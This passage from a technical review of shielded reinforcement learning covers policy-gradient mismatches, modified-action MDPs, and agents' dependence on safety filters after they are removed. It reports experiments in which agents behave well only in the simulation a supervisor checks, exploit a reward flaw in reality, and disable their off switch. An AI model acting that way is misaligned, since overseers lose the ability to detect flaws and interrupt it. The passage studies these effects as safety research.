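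The study also derives the difference between the correct gradient and the mismatched one, and its result matches the extra term calculated earlier for PPO. That term pushes the base policy away from invalid actions only when the average score in a state is positive, so the study goes too far when it concludes from this result that the mismatched gradient is valid because it improves both policies at once.

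The off-policy algorithm has a related limitation. Reweighting multiplies each sample's score by $\pi(a|s)/\pi^+(a|s)$. For a valid action under a hard mask, this ratio equals the base policy's total probability of choosing a valid action. The reweighted average score in a state is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}\left[\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi^+(a|s)}\,\Psi(s,a)\right] = \sum_{a\ \text{valid}} \pi(a|s)\,\Psi(s,a)$$

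This is the base policy's average score if every invalid action scores 0. The base policy learns to avoid invalid actions if valid ones have positive scores, but if all the valid actions have negative scores, invalid actions look better. Reweighting can't fix this, because the data contain no invalid actions. The algorithm's good results therefore might not carry over to tasks with mostly negative rewards.

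### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

For a shield to make a visible difference in a fair comparison, the task should be one where unshielded agents often break the rule and the shield usually leaves at least two safe actions. CartSafe has too few violations by its own measure, and in Centipede the shield leaves only one action. The comparison should count actual violations, such as the share of steps the cart spends in the forbidden zone, instead of relying on the shield's estimate of safety. It should also report violations in training and evaluation separately, because an agent may act differently while exploring than it does after training.

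Both learners need the same shield, which takes little time to arrange. In Carr and colleagues' tasks, computing a shield took between 2 and 167 seconds, and every learner could then use it. The effect of a probabilistic shield also depends on how spread out the base policy is, so giving both learners the same shielding rule isn't enough. The simplest solution is to give both a softmax policy, sample from it in evaluation too, and adjust the temperature and the entropy bonus until the unshielded agents explore about equally. Adding a hard shield as a second condition would show how much of any difference comes from the shield's softness.

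Each learner also needs a correct implementation. PPO should use $\pi^+$ in both the numerator and the denominator of its probability ratio. DQN's target should leave out blocked actions or, with a probabilistic shield, follow a stated rule for actions that are very unlikely to be safe.

To separate the effect of the shield from that of the penalty, each learner should be trained in four versions: with neither, with only the shield on its actions, with only the penalty in its loss, and with both. Using the same $\alpha$ for both learners wouldn't make the penalties equally strong, because PPO's loss combines the penalty with advantages, while PLTD's combines it with squared errors. A better comparison would train each learner with a range of $\alpha$ values and plot reward against the number of violations. One learner is clearly better if it earns more reward at every number of violations.

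The agents should also get the same number of steps in the environment, because each step risks a violation. DQN can then reuse its data any number of times, since data reuse is an advantage of off-policy learning. Each learner should get the same amount of tuning, with and without the shield, because settings that work well for an unshielded agent may not suit a shielded one.

With five seeds per agent, a standard significance test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shielded DQN and shielded PPO only if the difference is about twice the standard deviation between seeds. With three seeds, the difference has to be about three times the standard deviation for the same chance. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation with that chance takes about 17 seeds per agent.

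This comparison takes little compute on a task as small as CartSafe. Two learners in four versions with 20 seeds each make 160 training runs. At 100,000 steps per run, that is 16 million steps for one setting of $\alpha$. Testing another setting requires rerunning only the versions with a penalty.

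## Does the agent take the shield into account, and does it stay safe without it?

An agent takes its shield into account if it learns to choose the actions that are best given what the shield will do. Whether it learns this depends mostly on which next action its update target uses and on whether it records the proposed action or the executed one. Whether the algorithm is on-policy or off-policy is a poor guide. An agent that takes the shield into account can still be unsafe without it. A hard shield keeps the agent from ever experiencing the blocked actions, and agents trained behind one have often broken the safety rule once the shield was removed. They usually did better when training penalized unsafe proposals, removed the shield gradually or taught the policy to copy the shield.

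### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the MDP with a function that gives the probability of each executed action:

$$\pi^+(a|s) = \mathcal{P}_A(a\,|\,\pi,s)$$

They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which $\pi^+ = \pi$. They give the formula for a hard shield as one example. The function can depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in other states, so the model also covers a supervisor who tests the agent before letting it act, or a robot with a damaged motor.

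An agent can respond to such modifications in two ways. It can move towards states where the modifications interfere less, which Langlois and Everitt call an adversarial state incentive. It can also change its policy so that the modification has less effect in the current state, which they call an adversarial policy incentive.

They compare four learners, which all observe the executed action. The learners differ in how they value the next state $s'$.

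| Learner | Value of the next state | Result of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Highest estimate in $s'$ | Best policy for the unmodified MDP |
| Virtual SARSA | Estimate for an action drawn from the base policy $\pi$ | Best policy for the unmodified MDP |
| Empirical SARSA | Estimate for the action executed in $s'$ | Allows for later modifications but not the current one |
| Direct reward maximization | Not used, because the learner compares whole policies by their total reward | Best policy for the modified process |

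The proof for Q-learning is short. The update for $(s,a)$ uses what happened after $a$ was executed and takes a maximum over next actions, as if the agent could choose freely among them. The function $\mathcal{P}_A$ does not appear in the update, so the estimates converge to the values of an environment without modifications. Virtual SARSA converges to the same values because its base policy gradually becomes greedy, so the next action it samples becomes the best one.

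Empirical SARSA uses the next action that the environment received, so its estimates include future modifications. But when it picks an action in the current state, it takes the one with the highest estimate, as if nothing could change that choice. Its equations may also have no solution. Langlois and Everitt give an example of this in which the modification applies only if the agent is certain to pick a particular action. That action is the best choice until the agent is certain to pick it, when it becomes a bad one.

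The convergence results for Q-learning and both versions of SARSA assume a table of values, suitable learning rates and infinitely many visits to every state-action pair.

### Agents under a supervisor

In Langlois and Everitt's main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and with probability 0.1 it ends up in the other one. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. If the agent is in reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

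Each learner trained for 10 million steps and reached the same policy in all 100 runs. Direct reward maximization used an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a policy and moves towards those that get more reward. The last column is calculated from the task's rules and assumes the agent no longer explores.

| Learner | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
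| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that always chooses reality and completes the task would get a reward of 1.8. The evolution strategy gets more by behaving well only in the simulation that the supervisor checks, though it needed far more training data to find this policy. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual SARSA are preferable here despite their low reward, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

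Two more tasks come from a 2017 collection of safety gridworlds by Jan Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later actions random. Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical SARSA and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. In both tasks, an agent either takes changes to its actions into account or ignores them, and it cannot tell a legitimate interruption from damage it has done to itself.

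### Why the on-policy/off-policy division doesn't settle it

Leike and colleagues ran Q-learning and ordinary SARSA on these tasks and suggested that the two differed because Q-learning is off-policy and SARSA is on-policy. Langlois and Everitt reject this explanation because virtual SARSA, which they class as on-policy, learns the same policy as Q-learning. The evolution strategy is also on-policy, yet it differs from both versions of SARSA.

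Whether virtual SARSA contradicts the explanation by Leike and colleagues depends on the definition of on-policy. Virtual SARSA draws its next action from the current base policy, which is why it has been called on-policy. But by the definition used here it is off-policy, because it learns about the base policy from data produced by the modified policy. Virtual SARSA is therefore consistent with the explanation. The explanation still doesn't predict how fully a learner adapts, since empirical SARSA and the evolution strategy reach different policies. Q-learning with a masked target is a clearer counterexample, because it is off-policy and adapts to its shield.

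The work also generalizes a 2016 result by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on safely interruptible agents, which don't learn to prevent or seek out interruptions by their operator. Orseau and Armstrong considered interruptions that temporarily replace the agent's policy with a fixed one. They showed that Q-learning and a modified version of SARSA are safely interruptible, whereas ordinary SARSA isn't. Langlois and Everitt extend the Q-learning result to any modification of the agent's actions, including ones that depend on its policy.

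### What changes with a hard shield

The theorem for Q-learning requires the agent to experience every action in every state, which a hard shield prevents. The supervisor in the simulation task is less strict. The Q-learning agent had three actions and explored with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so even an agent that prefers to exploit the flaw chooses another action in about 7% of the supervisor's tests. After those tests, the supervisor lets it act in reality, where it sometimes exploits the flaw and receives the reward of 3.

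In the forked-path example from the section on masking, the first path is worth 2, and the second leads to a fork with an unsafe branch worth 3 and a safe branch worth 1. Suppose the shield replaces the unsafe branch with the safe one, the agent records executed actions, and there is no discounting. The table gives the value each learner eventually assigns to the second path, once it has stopped exploring. The agent takes the second path if this value is above 2.

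| Learner | Shield is off on 1% of visits | Shield is always on, unsafe branch starts at 0 | Shield is always on, unsafe branch starts at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, unmasked target | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Virtual SARSA | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Empirical SARSA | 1.02 | 1 | 1 |
| Q-learning, masked target | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the shield has occasional gaps, ordinary Q-learning behaves as the theorem predicts. It learns the true value of the unsafe branch, takes the second path and nearly always gets 1. If the shield has no gaps, the blocked action keeps its initial value, so the agent chooses correctly only if that value is low enough.

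The masked target gives the right answer in every column. This fits Langlois and Everitt's general convergence theorem, which allows any rule for choosing the next action in the target, including picking the safe action with the highest estimate. Under that rule, as in the earlier convergence result, the agent needs to try every safe action infinitely often, but not the unsafe ones. If the agent also masks its own choice of action, it takes the shield into account in both the current step and later ones.

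The agent can also record the action it proposed instead of the one that was executed. The shield is then part of the environment, and even ordinary Q-learning adapts to it. Langlois and Everitt point out that this would have taught Q-learning to avoid the whisky. Recording the proposed action works only if the modification depends on what the agent does in the current state, so it wouldn't work for a supervisor who tests the agent elsewhere.

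*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves a similar result for safety filters, which is what control engineers usually call shields that correct actions. If the filter prevents every violation and intervenes no more than necessary, an agent trained in the filtered environment converges to the best policy that satisfies the safety rule. The theorem assumes that the learning algorithm converges on ordinary MDPs.

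### Where PPO belongs

PPO with $\log \pi^+$ follows the gradient of the shielded policy's return. It is therefore a form of direct reward maximization and should take the shield fully into account, unless local optima or clipping interfere. Unlike an evolution strategy, it needs the shield's formula to compute its gradient.

This can reward PPO for counteracting a probabilistic shield. Suppose accelerating is safe with probability 0.28 and all other actions are certainly safe. If the highest return requires accelerating half the time, the base policy can achieve this by raising its probability of accelerating to 0.78, because $0.28 \times 0.78 \approx 0.22$, which equals the probability left for the other actions. PLPG's safety term penalizes this. The base policy can't counteract a hard shield this way, because a blocked action's shielded probability is always 0. The agent can still prefer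 states where the shield blocks less.

In the supervisor task, the choice of gradient could determine whether the flaw is obvious or hidden. If PPO had the supervisor's formula inside $\log \pi^+$, exploiting the flaw in simulation would raise the probability of an abort in reality, so the agent could learn to look harmless in simulation. If PPO treated the supervisor as part of the environment and used $\log \pi$, the gradient would omit this effect, and the agent would probably learn the same policy as empirical SARSA. These are predictions, because nobody in these experiments ran PPO on the task.

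Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE on a task with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, where the modification favours whichever actions the agent makes unlikely. The evolution strategy gave the worst action a probability of 0.65 and earned 0.55 on average. REINFORCE split its choices about equally between the two better actions and earned −0.54, less than Q-learning's −0.46. REINFORCE wasn't maximizing the reward it received, because moving some probability from the best action to the middle one would have increased that reward. They leave the explanation to future work, but a plausible one is the mismatch between $\log \pi$ and $\log \pi^+$, because ordinary REINFORCE computes its gradient from the base policy.

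### Why blocked actions stay untrained

An agent benefits from taking the shield into account as long as the shield stays on. Once the shield is removed, the agent acts on preferences that had no effect during training.

If a tabular Q-learner records executed actions, a blocked action keeps its initial value estimate, whether or not the learning target masks blocked actions. If that estimate is higher than the best safe action's, a greedy agent takes the blocked action the first time it visits the state without the shield.

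In PPO with $\log \pi^+$, the blocked action's logit gets no gradient, but its base probability still changes as the other logits move. Suppose there are five actions, every logit starts at 0, and the shield blocks one action. With separate logits for each state and plain gradient steps, the average of the four safe logits stays at 0. Training continues until the shielded policy takes the best action 99% of the time and splits the rest equally. The best action's logit is then 4.27, and the other safe logits are −1.42. Without the shield, the policy takes the blocked action with probability

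$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{4.27} + 3e^{-1.42} + e^{0}} \approx 0.014$$

This is more than the other three safe actions combined. Over 50 visits to such states, the chance of at least one unsafe action is about 50%. An agent that always takes its most likely action would be safe in this example, so a test of greedy behaviour could miss the problem.

Recording proposed actions does train these preferences, but it gives an unsafe action the value of the action that replaces it. That value is correct only while the shield is on.

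Several training signals can correct this:

- An intervention penalty makes an unsafe proposal worth less than the action that replaces it.
- A safety loss computed from the base policy, $-\log P_\pi(\text{safe}|s)$, lowers the blocked action's logit directly.
- Imitation trains the policy to propose what the shield would have executed.
- A simulator can estimate what the blocked action would have done and add the result to the training data.
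- Turning the shield off some of the time lets the agent experience the real consequences, at the cost of real violations.

Most of these signals still apply only in states the agent visits. A good shield keeps the agent out of dangerous states, so a single mistake after the shield is removed can take it to a state where it has never had to act.

### Switching the shield off suddenly or gradually

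Carr and colleagues conclude that agents remain safe after initial training with a shield, so a designer can eventually turn off an overly cautious one. They trained agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes on their six partially observable gridworlds, then either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the violations for REINFORCE over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks, with at most one violation per episode.

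| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

The conclusion fits the results for gradual removal of the shield, after which the agents broke the rule in 0.1% of episodes. After sudden removal, they broke it in 10% of episodes, half as often as agents that never had a shield. All 1,867 violations during learning must have happened after the first 1,000 episodes, so the agents broke the rule in nearly half of the remaining episodes.

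The agents also kept learning after the shield was removed, so they could learn from their own violations. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training behind a shield is enough to make a policy safe. Gradual removal may have worked better because the agent experienced a few unsafe outcomes at a time while the shield still helped it reach the goal. There were few violations during learning partly because the shield prevented some.

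Carr and colleagues ran the same test with DQN but show those results only as curves. The exact figures cover a single policy-gradient method.

### Penalties and dependence on the shield

In the largest of these tests, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents with PPO and SAC, froze their policies, and evaluated each with and without a safety filter (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*). The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the filter enforced speed limits that became stricter near the target.

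The next table shows PPO's results for two-dimensional docking, averaged over ten seeds with 100 test episodes each. The safety filter switches to a backup controller when the spacecraft is about to leave a precomputed safe set.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter | Interventions per episode with filter | Violations per episode without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60% | 47% | 269 | 132 |
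| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Filter, proposed action | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Filter, proposed action with penalty | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Filter, executed action | 0% | 0% | 371 | 18 |

The agents trained with a filter and no intervention penalty depended on the filter to stay safe. Without it, their success rate fell by only two percentage points, but they had 155 violations in episodes that lasted about 230 steps. The intervention penalty reduced this to about one violation, although it was only 0.001 per intervention, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. The penalty for 242 interventions would have totalled 0.24.

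Agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for violations were just as safe in the end. On this task, the filter improved safety mainly by preventing violations during training, and the agent learned from the penalty to act safely by itself.

The penalty didn't always stop agents from depending on the filter. Another filter simulates the backup controller to determine what is safe. When this filter was removed in two-dimensional docking, the success rate fell from 92% to 34% for agents trained without a penalty, and from 73% to 46% for those trained with one. In three dimensions, the penalized agents did equally well with and without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues found that dependence on the filter also varied between random seeds, so one successful agent is weak evidence about a training method.

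They observed dependence more often with PPO than with SAC. The docking results are weak evidence for a general difference, because SAC rarely docked and the rewards had been chosen with PPO in mind. The comparison is clearer on the pendulum when the agents train on executed actions. Without the filter, SAC then kept the pendulum up for the full 200 steps, while PPO lasted 65 steps on average. This fits the earlier finding that PPO learns badly from executed actions.

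Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, also warn that agents may come to depend on a filter. They recommend a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction, which did best in their experiments with drones. But they kept the filter on during evaluation, so their results don't show whether agents trained with the penalty would stay safe without it.

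Adding a safety filter only after training can hurt performance. In one drone test, a PPO controller trained without a filter followed its path poorly once the filter was on, while a controller trained with the filter flew more smoothly.

Some recent methods keep the filter permanently. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots use the same filter in training and deployment and learn to "cooperate with the filter" by avoiding unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward and lets the policy adapt to the filter's interventions. Both methods avoid a conflict between reward and safety during training, but neither is designed to produce a policy that is safe without the filter.

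### Copying the shield into the policy

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) train simulated robots to cross an arena without hitting obstacles or one another. During training, a central filter makes the smallest change to the robots' actions that keeps them apart. The filter is then removed, and the trained policies act using only what each robot can sense nearby.

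The table shows the share of episodes with a collision after the shield is removed, for robots that control their acceleration. All policies were trained with three robots and four obstacles. Each figure covers three seeds, with 100 episodes per seed.

| Training | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% |
| Copying the filter only | 0% | 2.0% |
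| SAC and copying | 0% | 13.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning and copying | 0% | 7.0% |

SAC had no collisions during training because the filter corrected its actions. Its critic therefore couldn't distinguish unsafe proposals from the safe actions that replaced them, as in the earlier tie between accelerating and braking.

Implicit Q-learning avoids this by learning only from executed actions. Its target uses a separately learned state value, so it never takes a maximum over actions that the data don't contain. It then trains the policy to imitate the executed actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than expected. Training therefore doesn't favor blocked actions. The policy's remaining collisions probably come from states that the filter kept out of the data.

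To cover those states, Gadipudi and colleagues generate artificial situations in which robots are close to an obstacle or to each other. They compute the filter's action in each situation and train the policy to copy it. This requires no steps in the environment, so it causes no collisions.

They also prove how accurate the copy has to be. Let $h$ be the distance to a safety boundary, which lies a margin $\rho$ away from an actual collision. The filter requires $h$ to shrink no faster than $\alpha_f h$ per second, where $\alpha_f$ sets how strictly it acts (unrelated to the safety coefficient $\alpha$). If the policy exceeds this rate by at most $\nu$, and $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step, then

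$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\alpha_f\Delta t)\,h_t - \Delta t\,\nu, \qquad \text{so } h_t \ge -\frac{\nu}{\alpha_f} \text{ at every step}$$

A robot that starts on the safe side therefore can't collide if $\nu < \alpha_f\rho$. With $\alpha_f = 2$ per second and a margin of 0.1 metres, the policy can exceed the allowed approach speed by almost 0.2 metres per second without a collision. Small errors don't add up over time, because the policy has to brake harder as it gets closer. This version of the proof covers robots that control their velocity directly. The bound is looser for robots that control their acceleration, like those in the table, and Gadipudi and colleagues rely on experiments for these.

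Penalties worked less well here than in the docking tasks. Gadipudi and colleagues retrained CBF-RL, a single-robot method that adds an intervention penalty and a further safety reward. With three robots and four obstacles, it reduced SAC's collision rate from 98.3% to 44%, but only 11% of the robots reached their goals. A single robot trained with the same method collided in only 2.7% of episodes and reached the goal in 99%.

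Copying the filter also has limits. Policies using a simpler network that received the whole scene as input had collisions in 7 to 8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles. Giving more weight to reward raised the share of robots that reached their goals from 93.2% to as much as 97.9%. This caused no collisions in the training setting, but it led to more collisions in the larger teams.
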